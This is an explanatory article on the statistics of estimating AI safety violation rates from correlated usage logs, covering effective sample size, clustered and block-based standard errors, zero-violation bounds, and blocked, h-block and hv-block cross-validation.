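# Blocked and hv-block cross-validation for safety estimates from the usage logs of deployed AI systems

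## Why can a safety estimate from usage logs be too optimistic?

Companies that offer AI systems to the public keep logs of what users asked and what the system answered. Developers use these logs to estimate how often a system misbehaves, and to build and test the monitors that watch for misbehaviour. The records in a log are not independent of one another, because one person may ask for the same kind of thing for weeks, and a change to the system can alter everybody's answers at once. The textbook statistical methods for both jobs mostly assume independent records. Blocked cross-validation and its variant, hv-block cross-validation, come from the statistics of time series, where neighbouring records often resemble one another. Both methods hold out whole stretches of time for testing, and hv-block also discards the records on either side of each stretch.

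### What a usage log contains

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024 to anyone who agreed to have their chats recorded. The public log contains 2,639,415 turns, each a user message and the model's reply, in 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. An address is a rough stand-in for a user, since some people's addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. Each conversation also has a timestamp. Every turn therefore belongs to a conversation, a user and a day, and it may resemble other turns from the same conversation, user or day.

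To estimate safety from a log, someone has to grade the logged responses or conversations, usually with a classifier or a second language model given fixed instructions. The violation rate is the share that this fixed procedure marks as unsafe, and it depends a good deal on which procedure is used. When Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic toxicity detectors over the chatbot's turns, at least one detector flagged 6.58% of them, but only 2.50% were flagged by both.

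The violation rate also depends on whether it is counted by turn or by conversation. In an invented log of 1,000 turns in 400 conversations, where all 12 unsafe turns fall in the same 3 conversations, the rate is 1.2% by turn and 0.75% by conversation. Developers use both units. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.4 harassment violations per 100,000 turns of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than one in a thousand conversations with Anthropic's Claude had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality.

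### How the records depend on one another

Write $Y_t = 1$ if turn $t$ is unsafe and $Y_t = 0$ if it is safe. Autocorrelation is the correlation between records of one series as a function of the time between them:

$$\rho(k) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y_t, Y_{t+k})}{\mathrm{Var}(Y_t)}$$

Suppose 1% of turns are unsafe overall, but the turn right after an unsafe one is unsafe 20.8% of the time. The autocorrelation between consecutive turns is then 0.2.

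If each turn in this example depends only on the turn before it, the correlation falls to a fifth of its value with each further turn. Five turns after a violation, the chance of another is down to 1.03%, barely above the overall rate. Records far apart in time are therefore almost independent, a property called weak dependence. Mixing coefficients measure how fast the dependence fades.

Stationarity, a separate property, holds when shifting all the records in time leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In a stationary log, the chance that two turns ten minutes apart are both unsafe is the same in January as in June. WildChat was not stationary, because its share of toxic replies dropped sharply after June 2023. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to an update of OpenAI's models on 27 June. A common shock is an event like this one that changes the violation rate for many users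 at once.

Methods that hold out blocks of time rely on weak dependence, which makes distant blocks nearly independent, and on stationarity, which means the blocks come from the same distribution. *Rademacher upper bounds for cross-validation errors with an application to the lasso* (2020) uses both assumptions to extend error bounds for cross-validation from independent data to time series.

User habits cast doubt on the assumption of weak dependence. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. The complexity of a user's messages rose by only 6–10% over that user's history, and differences between heavy and light users were about ten times larger than these changes. The study did not measure violations, but if a user's tendency to make risky requests is as persistent as the habits it did measure, that user's records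 from April and September will still resemble each other, no matter how many other people's turns are between them.

Conversations from different users can also be dependent. WildChat contains jailbreak prompts (texts meant to trick a model into producing restricted content) that people had copied from the internet. The most frequent one appears 3,903 times, from 211 users.

An estimate from such a log can go wrong in three ways: its error bar can be too narrow, leakage can spoil the test of a fitted component, and future use can differ from the logged use. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others.

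### An error bar that is too narrow

Suppose the model and the grader both stay fixed. The violation rate is then an average of zeros and ones, and correlation does not bias an average. It does change how far the average is likely to stray from the true rate. The usual standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a rate $p$ and $n$ records, leaves out the covariance terms in the full variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(Y_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(Y_i, Y_j)\Big]$$

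With $n$ records the second sum has $n(n-1)$ terms, so even small positive covariances can add up to more than the first.

Another invented log shows the size of the effect. It has 10,000 conversations of ten turns each, and 100 of the 100,000 turns are unsafe. If turns were independent, the 95% interval for the violation rate would run from about 80 to 120 per 100,000. Now suppose that either all the turns in a conversation are unsafe or none are, so the 100 unsafe turns come from ten conversations. The estimate is still 100 per 100,000, but the interval runs from about 38 to 162. The log's effective sample size, the number of independent records that would give the same precision, is then 10,000.

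In real test results, treating related questions as independent also makes the standard error too small, by amounts that vary widely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, first as if all questions were independent and then allowing for groups of related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, allowing for groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each question in many languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. These factors come from benchmarks and don't carry over to usage logs, so each log needs its own calculation. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, the evaluation literature has largely reported scores with no error bars.

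Adjusting for clusters can also make the error bar too wide, though. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated a population of ten million units in 100 clusters and estimated an average effect from a random 1% of the units. The standard error was 0.100 with an adjustment for clusters and 0.004 without it. The smaller one was correct because the target was that same population and the sample included every cluster. The adjustment becomes necessary when the target population includes clusters that the sample missed.

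Whether an error bar from a usage log is wide enough depends on which period the developer wants to know about. A random sample of turns from two weeks of traffic, with the simple formula, gives a sound error bar for the violation rate in those two weeks. The same error bar is too narrow for the rate in a typical two weeks, because the log covers only one such period. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly and used the simple formula, so their error bars suit the rate in the period they sampled. For the rate in a typical period, an analyst can use a block-based variance estimate, which involves cutting the log into long consecutive stretches, computing the violation rate in each, and calculating the standard error from how much those rates vary.

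### A test on near-copies of the training data

Testing a component on the same log data used to fit it gives too good a result. This applies to a harm classifier trained on graded turns, a monitor's alarm threshold, the calibration of a grader's scores against human labels, and a forecast of next month's violation rate whose coefficients were fitted to past months. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, trace the problem back to work of the early 1930s.

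Cross-validation is the standard fix. In ordinary k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the records into $k$ equal parts, or folds, usually after shuffling them. The analyst fits the component on all folds but one, measures its error on the fold left out, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. The estimate is the average of the $k$ errors. With 1,000 graded conversations and $k = 5$, the analyst trains five classifiers, each on 800 conversations, and tests each on the other 200.

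Estimating a fixed model's overall violation rate doesn't require blocked or hv-block cross-validation, because nothing is fitted to the log. Averaging the violation rates of five equal folds gives the overall rate, however the log is split. A gap around the test fold makes no difference either, because it only removes training records, and a plain average doesn't use any. But if someone tuned the grader on the same log, the grader is a fitted component and its accuracy does need a proper test.

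The held-out records in such a test must stand in for new data, which Arlot and Celisse define as data independent of the training set and with the same distribution. Random-fold cross-validation, which assigns records to folds by chance, fails the independence condition when the log is full of near-copies. With five folds, if a held-out prompt has one near-copy in the log, there is an 80% chance that the near-copy is in the training data. If it has three, the chance that at least one is there exceeds 99%. The classifier can then score well by matching the prompt to a labelled near-copy it was trained on. This is leakage, in which information about the test records reaches the classifier through related training records.

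Leakage is common even in datasets that researchers have used for years. The UCR archive is a standard collection of 128 datasets for classifying time series. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) reports that in 41 of them, the test set is not independent of the training set. Seventeen contain exact duplicates, and in one of these, 67 of the 180 test series also appear in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered a classifier's accuracy on several of these datasets.

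Data on harmful content have a version of this problem that is closer to the one in usage logs. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) describes a widely used hate-speech dataset in which a few prolific authors wrote most of the hateful messages. Splitting the data by message puts these authors in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can learn to recognise them instead of hate speech. Other researchers had responded by splitting the data by user and limiting the number of messages from each.

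*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a larger gap for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One of them reached an AUC of 0.996 in 5-fold cross-validation. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.) When the test set was an entire source dataset that the classifier had never seen, its AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Leakage does not explain all of that drop, because a new source also brings new kinds of prompt, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

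*Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) argues that in many scenarios random-fold cross-validation is not too optimistic. Whether it is depends largely on what the component will meet in use. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* similarly distinguishes classifiers meant for unfamiliar subjects, which need testing on unfamiliar subjects, from those meant to re-identify known subjects, which need testing on new recordings of the same subjects. A monitor that will mostly see returning users may legitimately rely on their habits, and a test that uses only held-out users would make it look worse than it is. But random folds give a developer little information about how the monitor will handle a new jailbreak or a wave of new users.

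Blocked cross-validation reduces leakage between records close together in time by making each test fold a contiguous stretch of the log. The hv-block version adds a gap between the test fold and the training data. *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* (2019) credits this version to the econometrician Jeff Racine, who proposed it in 2000, and recommends it for data with temporal, spatial or hierarchical dependence. *Beyond average warming* (2026) applies a version of it to temperature records.

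No published study appears to have applied hv-block cross-validation to the safety logs of an AI system. Its use there is a proposal based on established statistics. Moving from temperatures to chats is a large step, because a usage log mixes the series of many thousands of users, unlike the single series from a weather station. A user's habits can also last for months, so a gap of a few days between training and test data does not remove the dependence they create.

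### A future unlike the log

Block-based variance estimates and blocked cross-validation use only the traffic in the log, so neither can correct for traffic missing from it.

Such traffic can arrive quickly. Simple information lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of all Copilot tasks within six months, although individual users hardly changed. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute trends of this kind to new users with different habits. A log can therefore drift even when each user behaves consistently. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations on which users had left feedback and found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential, their term for the risk that a chat distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions, became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not determine the cause, which may be a change in who leaves feedback. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by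 simulating deployment* (2026) also warns that historical traffic may not match later use. The estimate can also be too pessimistic. For example, a forecast from WildChat's first two months would have overstated the toxicity of later replies.

Suppose the system behind the invented log, with its 100 violations per 100,000 turns, gains a feature that draws in users whose rate is 300, and these users soon make up half the traffic. The overall rate is now 200, which is outside both the naive interval and the careful one (38 to 162). For series that are not stationary, Arlot and Celisse see only one reasonable approach in general, which is to train on the earlier part and test on the later part. This approach, called forward validation, tests a fitted component under changes that took place between the two periods, but not under future changes.

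## How much evidence does a correlated log contain?

A log of 100,000 graded turns may measure a violation rate as precisely as 100,000 independent turns would, or only as precisely as a few thousand would, depending on the sum of the covariances between turns. As before, the model and the grader stay fixed, and the developer only takes the average $\bar Y$ of $n$ turns to estimate the long-run rate $p$ that the same system would show over many such periods.

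### Dependence between neighbouring turns

If the log is stationary, every turn has the same variance, $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, and two turns $k$ places apart have covariance $\sigma^2\rho(k)$ wherever they are in the log. There are $n-k$ such pairs, and the double sum in the variance formula counts each pair twice. Collecting the terms gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\rho(k)\Big]$$

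The expression in square brackets is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance. Dividing $n$ by this factor gives the effective sample size.

Under first-order autocorrelation, each turn depends on the past only through the turn just before it, and $\rho(k) = r^k$. In a long log, $k/n$ is close to zero at every distance where $r^k$ still matters. The factor is then $1 + 2(r + r^2 + \dots) = 1 + 2r/(1-r) = (1+r)/(1-r)$, so

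$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

For 100,000 turns, the effective sample size is about 66,700 at $r = 0.2$, 33,300 at $r = 0.5$ and 5,300 at $r = 0.9$. The standard error grows with the square root of the factor by which the sample size shrinks, so at $r = 0.9$ it is 4.4 times what it would be for independent turns.

This formula can greatly overstate the effective sample size of a real log, because the turns of different users interleave. Suppose a log contains 20 turns from each of 5,000 users, in random order, and any two turns from the same user have correlation 0.3. Two neighbouring records almost always come from different users, so the measured $r$ is only about 0.00006, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 99,989. The correct value is about 14,900. The formula misses the correlations because they are spread thinly over all distances up to 100,000 records. Reordering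 a log changes neither its average nor the variance of that average, so shuffling the records doesn't increase the effective sample size.

### Turns from the same user

Grouping the turns by user gets around the interleaving. Suppose each user contributes $m$ turns, two turns from the same user have correlation $c$, and different users are independent. Each of the $n$ turns then has $m-1$ partners with which it shares a covariance of $c\sigma^2$, and the variance is

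$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (m-1)c\big]$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. It equals 1 when $c = 0$, and it equals $m$ when all of a user's turns are alike, so that each user counts as one observation. *Understanding between-cluster variation in prevalence* (Chatfield and Farewell, 2021) gives the same factor for medical trials that randomise whole clinics or school classes, which need that many times as many participants as trials that randomise individuals. In the invented log of 5,000 users, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the 100,000 turns contain about as much evidence as $100{,}000/6.7 \approx 14{,}900$ independent turns.

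If $c = 0.3$, a few users account for a large share of the violations in the log. When one of a user's turns is unsafe, the chance that another given turn from that user is unsafe is $p + c(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall rate of unsafe turns. With $p = 0.001$, that chance is about 30%, or 300 times the overall rate.

Health data point to much smaller values for rare outcomes. Gulliford, Adams and colleagues (2005), in *Intraclass correlation coefficient and outcome prevalence are associated in clustered binary data*, collected 324 estimates of within-cluster correlation from British general practices and a review of health studies, and found lower correlations for rarer outcomes. The predicted correlations in the two datasets were 0.075 and 0.046 for an outcome with 40% prevalence, but only 0.008 and 0.002 for one with 1% prevalence. Chatfield and Farewell propose, as a rule of thumb, that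 a plausible correlation is no larger than the prevalence. For a violation rate of 0.001, this would cap $c$ at about 0.001. The design effect for 20 turns per user would then be 1.02, which an analyst could ignore.

The rule probably does not carry over to AI users. It rests on an argument about how evenly rates are likely to spread across clusters, and its source describes such judgements as tentative and specific to the application. A clinic has many patients with different complaints, while a single user may have set out to get forbidden content. Users who sent the most frequent jailbreak prompt in WildChat sent it more than 18 times each on average. A developer therefore has to estimate $c$ separately for each kind of violation, using graded turns from the log in question.

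Users also differ in how much they send. When clusters are unequal, $m$ in the formula becomes $\sum_g m_g^2/n$, where $m_g$ is the size of cluster $g$. This is the average cluster size for a randomly chosen turn, and it can be far above the ordinary average. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed two weeks of traffic on a platform for AI agents, with 11.69 million requests in 948,400 sessions. The median session had two requests and the mean was about 12, but the largest 5% of sessions made 56.1% of all requests. These figures imply that a randomly chosen request belongs to a session of at least 80 requests on average. With $c = 0.05$, using the mean session size gives a design effect of 1.6, when it should be at least 5 with the average weighted by session size.

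The size of a cluster also depends on what counts as a record. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) defines a turn as a user's request and the complete response, during which an agent may make many model calls without further human input. *CacheWise* (2026) counts each call as a turn, and found orders of magnitude more turns in coding-agent sessions than in earlier datasets. A developer who grades every call gets a much larger $n$ than one who grades every conversation, but most of the increase may be repetition. Grading fewer calls per session, a form of thinning, lowers the design effect. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* makes the same point about health surveys, where smaller clusters can make up for some of the precision lost by sampling fewer people.

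Dependence also affects forecasts of the number of failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent 90 risky prompts to several models, 100 times each at the lowest temperature setting, and multiplied the measured failure rate $\hat p$ by a number of queries $Q$ to get the expected number of failures, $Q \times \hat p$. This gives 1,262 failures per 100,000 queries for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful answers are counted. Broadwater states that the calculation assumes independent responses under fixed conditions, calls the result a first-order approximation, and warns that error bars based on independence may be optimistic.

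The expected number is the same whether or not the queries are independent, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. It is correct only if $\hat p$ is the right rate for the traffic, which is a strong assumption when the prompts come from a benchmark. Independence matters for the spread around the expected number. With independent queries, the count of 1,262 would have a standard deviation of about 35. With the design effect of 6.7 from the invented log, the standard deviation would be about 91.

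### A log with no violations

For serious kinds of misuse, a log may contain no violations at all. The usual standard error is then zero, which is wrong, so analysts use the rule of three. If turns are independent and the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ turns are all safe is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. It falls to 5% when $pn = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about $3/n$. With 100,000 safe turns, the bound is 3 per 100,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

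A simple correction for dependence replaces $n$ with the effective sample size. In the invented log with 20 turns per user and $c = 0.3$, the bound becomes $3 \times 6.7 \approx 20$ per 100,000.

This is only an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the probability of seeing no violations. That probability depends on how violation rates are distributed over users, and $c$ captures only one feature of that distribution. The table gives the bound for several invented populations, each with 5,000 users, 20 turns per user and no violations in the log. The middle four rows have $c = 0.3$.

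| How violations are spread over users | 95% upper bound per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| All turns independent | 3 |
| A few users whose every turn is unsafe cause 30% of violations; the rest are spread evenly | 4 |
| Users' rates follow a beta distribution | 10 |
| A few users are unsafe in 30% of their turns; all others never are | 18 |
| Design-effect approximation | 20 |
| No assumption except that users are independent | 60 |

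The beta distribution is a flexible curve for proportions between 0 and 1, and Chatfield and Farewell use it to describe how cluster rates vary. The last row applies the rule of three to users. If none of 5,000 users had an unsafe turn, at most about 3 in 5,000 such users would have one, and in the worst case all of their turns would be unsafe. This bound is loose, but it requires no guess about $c$.

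Anything tighter requires a guess at $c$, because a log full of zeros contains no variation from which to estimate it. Official statisticians have the same problem. For survey percentages in general, the CDC, the US public health agency, uses an exact binomial interval with the effective sample size, which works well near zero but tends to give intervals that are too wide. For zero events, however, the standard at NCHS, the agency's statistics centre, is to use the ordinary sample size and flag the estimate for review by a statistician. For the invented log, the ordinary sample size gives 3 per 100,000, the most favourable number in the table. A developer who reports that number should at least give the number of users alongside the number of turns.

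### Days that are worse for everyone

So far, different users have been independent. A common shock makes their turns correlated as well. Suppose, in another invented case, that a system has a long-run violation rate of 0.001, but each day has its own rate, which varies around 0.001 with a standard deviation of $\tau = 0.0005$. The log covers $D = 28$ days with $N = 100{,}000$ turns a day. The binomial standard error for 2.8 million turns is

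$$\sqrt{\frac{0.001 \times 0.999}{2{,}800{,}000}} \approx 0.000019$$

If the daily rates are independent of one another, the true variance is close to the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) \approx \frac{\tau^2}{D} + \frac{p(1-p)}{DN}$$

The standard error is then about 0.000096, five times as large. The 95% interval runs from 81 to 119 violations per 100,000 turns, instead of from 96 to 104.

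Adding more turns per day barely reduces the standard error, because $N$ appears only in the smaller part. With a million turns a day, the standard error falls from 0.000096 to 0.000095, while doubling the number of days lowers it to 0.000068. The original log has an effective sample size of about 108,000, so grading all 2.8 million turns gives only as much precision as grading 108,000 independent turns, about 26 times fewer.

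Two turns from the same day have a correlation of only $\tau^2/(p(1-p)) = 0.00025$, well under the cap that Chatfield and Farewell consider plausible. An analyst who looked at pairs of turns would probably miss it. But each turn shares its day with 99,999 others, so the design effect is $1 + 99{,}999 \times 0.00025 \approx 26$.

The example is also somewhat optimistic because it assumes the days are independent. If bad days tend to follow one another, with an autocorrelation of 0.5 between the rates of successive days, the standard error rises to about 0.00016. The binomial formula remains correct for the rate in these particular 28 days, as opposed to a typical month.

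### Estimating the error bar from the log

In practice nobody knows $r$, $c$ or $\tau$. Clustered standard errors, the block jackknife and the block bootstrap estimate the error bar directly from the variation between parts of the log.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for benchmarks with related questions. Write $Y_{g,i}$ for the grade of turn $i$ in cluster $g$. The method takes the usual squared standard error and adds the products of deviations for all pairs within a cluster:

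$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_g\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(Y_{g,i}-\bar Y)(Y_{g,j}-\bar Y)$$

An easier way to compute the standard error gives practically the same number in a large log. The analyst adds up the deviations $Y_{g,i} - \bar Y$ within each cluster, squares the totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by $n$. The earlier invented log had ten wholly unsafe conversations among 10,000, each with ten turns. The deviations total 9.99 in each unsafe conversation and $-0.01$ in each safe one. The squared totals sum to 999, and $\sqrt{999}/100{,}000$ is 0.000316, which is the standard error behind the earlier interval of 38 to 162 per 100,000.

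The method allows any dependence within a cluster, but the clusters must be independent of one another. There must also be many of them, and none can be large enough to dominate the sum. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) advises clustering on the unit of randomisation, such as the passage of text in a reading test. Choosing clusters is harder for a usage log and takes judgement, because nobody drew the users at random.

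Clustering by the wrong variable can leave the standard error almost uncorrected. Suppose that in the 28-day example each user appears on only one day and sends 20 turns. Clustering by user then gives a design effect of 1.005 and a standard error of 0.000019, nearly the same as the binomial one, because it leaves out correlation between different users on the same day. Clustering by day recovers the 0.000096, but it would miss dependence between days if the same users came back. An analyst can include both kinds of dependence by adding the variance clustered by user to the variance clustered by day, then subtracting the variance clustered by each combination of user and day so that pairs of turns sharing both aren't counted twice. This still leaves out pairs from different users on neighbouring days, which matter when a shock lasts a week.

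The block jackknife handles such shocks by using longer stretches of time. The analyst cuts the log into $B$ consecutive blocks of equal size, computes the overall rate $\bar Y$, and then computes the rate again $B$ times, leaving out a different block each time. With $\bar Y_{(-b)}$ for the rate without block $b$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{jack}} = \sqrt{\frac{B-1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\bar Y_{(-b)}-\bar Y\big)^2}$$

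Suppose four weeks with equal traffic have rates of 80, 120, 90 and 110 per 100,000. The overall rate is 100. Leaving out each week in turn gives 106.7, 93.3, 103.3 and 96.7, and the jackknife formula gives a standard error of 9.1. For a plain average, this is the same as dividing the standard deviation of the four weekly rates by $\sqrt 4$. The jackknife is more useful for quantities that are not plain averages, such as the share of unsafe turns that a monitor catches, because the analyst only has to recompute the quantity with each block removed.

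Four blocks are too few for a reliable standard error, because a standard deviation estimated from four values is typically off by about 40%, compared with about 14% for 28 values. To allow for this, the analyst multiplies the standard error by 3.18, the value from Student's t distribution for four blocks, instead of 1.96. This widens the 95% interval to 71–129.

The block bootstrap builds many artificial logs out of pieces of the real one. For a 28-day log and blocks of seven days, the steps are:

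1. List every run of seven consecutive days. The runs overlap, and there are 22 of them.
2. Draw four runs at random, allowing repeats, and join them into an artificial 28-day log.
3. Compute the violation rate of the artificial log.
4. Repeat the drawing a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting rates is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form an interval.

Drawing whole blocks preserves the dependence within each week. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws single turns, would lose it and reproduce the binomial error bar. Some dependence is still lost where two blocks meet, so the standard error tends to be slightly too small. Longer blocks lose less of it but leave fewer distinct blocks to draw from. *blocklength* (Stashevsky, 2022) is software for choosing the length.

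Both block methods need dependence to fade within about the length of a block, and the data to be stationary. If the violation rate rose from 50 per 100,000 in the first two weeks to 150 in the last two, after a change to the system prompt, the jackknife gives a rate of 100 with a standard error of 29. That rate is wrong for the system both before and after the change, and the standard error is calculated as if a single lasting change were random variation between weeks. None of these methods helps with a log that has no violations, because every cluster, block and artificial log then has a rate of zero, which makes the estimated standard error zero too.

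### Bursts of traffic and bursts of violations

Several companies have released or analysed serving traces, which record when each request reached a model and how long each request was. Engineers use these traces to plan capacity, and usually measure burstiness by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. It equals 1 when requests arrive independently at a constant rate, and exceeds 1 when they come in bursts.

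Much of this traffic is bursty. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.31 million requests collected over 213 days from a regional provider of OpenAI's models. Chat traffic followed working hours and the working week, while API requests came in irregular bursts. Burstiness can also change within a week. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service, where traffic to the largest general-purpose model was bursty on Monday and Tuesday and steady by Thursday. Traffic to reasoning models was mostly not bursty. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users between April 2025 and April 2026. Most models had bursty traffic, and for many of them busy periods tended to persist. On one popular model, many users became active at almost the same time, possibly because the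 accounts were related.

Weekend users may differ from weekday users, so blocks of whole weeks are safer than blocks of three or four days.

Bursts of requests do not by themselves prove that violations are correlated. Suppose that each of $n$ turns is unsafe with probability $p = 0.001$, independently of the other turns and of when it arrives. The variance of the violation rate is then $p(1-p)/n$, even if all the turns arrive within one minute. Violations per hour will rise and fall with traffic, so raw counts will show clusters, but the rate per turn will not. Conversely, requests can arrive at regular intervals while all the violations come from one user. None of these traces includes safety labels for the responses, and the one Nixon and colleagues released contains no prompts that anyone could grade afterwards.

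Bursts can still matter because of who causes them. In one of the workloads that Xiang and colleagues studied, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, and a few large clients accounted for most of the bursts. A burst from a client with an unusually high violation rate raises the overall rate, just as an influx of riskier users does.

Such concentration also limits how much we can learn from a log about clients in general. Traffic in which 29 clients send 90% of the requests has the same unequal-cluster term as traffic from at most 36 clients of equal size. The log's effective sample size therefore cannot exceed $36/c$, where $c$ is the correlation within a client, however many requests it contains. At $c = 0.01$, the limit is 3,600. The true limit may be higher, because a client may be a whole application with thousands of users, whose turns would be less alike than those of one person.

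Automated agents add another source of repetition. Of the tasks that Zheng and colleagues recorded, 35.8% started automatically, with no user involved. Among recurring tasks, 88.3% belonged to groups that typically repeated at least every 30 minutes. If one run of such a task produces an unsafe response, the next run may well do the same.

Whether it does depends on the grades and can't be determined from arrival times. A direct check is to compare how much the daily violation rate varies with how much it would vary if turns were independent. In the 28-day example, the daily rates would have a standard deviation of 0.0001 if turns were independent, but their actual standard deviation is about 0.0005. Squaring the ratio of the unrounded values gives the design effect of 26.

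## How do blocked, h-block and hv-block cross-validation work?

Cross-validation schemes for time series differ from random folds only in which records go into the training and test sets of each split. The analyst scores each prediction on a test record with a loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction is, such as 1 for a misclassified record and 0 for a correctly classified one.

The diagrams below show an invented log of 20 graded records, with the oldest on the left. A `T` marks a test record, a `#` marks a training record, and a dot marks a record that the split leaves out.

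### Blocked k-fold cross-validation

Blocked k-fold cross-validation works like the ordinary k-fold version, except that the analyst doesn't shuffle the records, and the folds are $k$ consecutive blocks of equal size. With $k = 5$, the splits are:

```
block 1    TTTT################
block 2    ####TTTT############
block 3    ########TTTT########
block 4    ############TTTT####
block 5    ################TTTT
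```

In most splits, some of the training records come from after the test block. This does no harm in a stationary log, because later records have the same distribution as earlier ones.

Blocking removes much of the dependence between test and training data, but not all of it. Suppose a log has 1,000 records, and records up to 50 places apart are dependent. With five random folds, about 96% of test records have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. With five blocks of 200, only test records near a boundary between blocks have a training record within 50 places, but that still includes 400 of the 1,000 records.

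### h-block cross-validation

Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation in 1994. It tests one record at a time and puts a gap around it:

1. Choose a test record $i$.
2. Discard the $h$ records on each side of it.
3. Fit the component to everything that remains, and measure its loss on record $i$.
4. Repeat for all $n$ records and average the losses.

With $h = 3$, four of the 20 splits are:

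```
record 1     T...################
record 2     .T...###############
record 10    ######...T...#######
record 20    ################...T
```

The records after the test record need discarding as much as the ones before it. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, explains why with a series in which each record is $\rho$ times the previous one plus a random shock. Write a record as $y_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the predictable part and $\varepsilon_i$ the shock, and let $\tilde\mu_i$ be the prediction from a component fitted without record $i$. The squared error is then

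$$(y_i - \tilde\mu_i)^2 = \varepsilon_i^2 + 2(\mu_i - \tilde\mu_i)\varepsilon_i + (\mu_i - \tilde\mu_i)^2$$

The last term is the component's own error, and the first is the same for every component. The middle term averages to zero only if the prediction is uncorrelated with the shock. But the shock also affects the records after $i$, and with no gap these are in the training set. A gap helps because the shock's effect fades. At $\rho = 0.5$, a record four places after the shock contains only 6% of it. The bias from having no gap disappears as the log grows, but it can change which model is selected in a small sample. Lusompa suggests that block methods may do better in small samples.

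The gap also makes the training set smaller. An interior split in the diagram trains on 13 records, although the developer will eventually fit the component to all 20. Components usually improve with more data, so the raw estimate is too pessimistic. Burman, Chow and Nolan therefore added a correction, similar to one that Burman had published for ordinary folds in 1989. Write $\ell_j(f)$ for the loss on record $j$ of the component $f$ fitted to the whole log, and $f_{(-i)}$ for the component fitted in split $i$. The corrected estimate is

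$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i\big(f_{(-i)}\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \ell_j(f) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j \ell_j\big(f_{(-i)}\big)$$

The first term is the raw estimate. The other two compare the full fit with the reduced fits on the whole log. Both terms are too low because they include training records, but most of that bias cancels in the subtraction. The difference is roughly the benefit of the extra training data.

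The correction is exact in one simple case, where the records are independent with variance 1, the component predicts the training average for every record, and the loss is the squared error. Training on 13 of the 20 records gives an expected loss of $1 + 1/13 = 1.077$ on a new record, while training on all 20 gives $1 + 1/20 = 1.050$. On the whole log, the expected loss is 0.950 for the full fit and 0.977 for a reduced fit. The correction is the full fit's loss on the log minus the reduced fit's, $-0.027$, which brings 1.077 down to 1.050.

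According to Arlot and Celisse, simulations show that the correction matters when $h/n$ is not small, especially in short series. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023) report in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* that Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed making $h$ a fixed proportion of the series, because in practice nobody knows how far the dependence reaches. Under this rule, $h/n$ is likely to be large enough for the correction to matter, and the training set falls short by the same proportion however long the log becomes.

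The scheme needs $n$ separate fits. For least-squares models, Racine (1997), in *Feasible Cross-Validatory Model Selection for General Stationary Processes*, showed how to get the same results with computation proportional to $n$ instead of $n^2$. A neural classifier has no such shortcut, so a developer would have to train it once per split.

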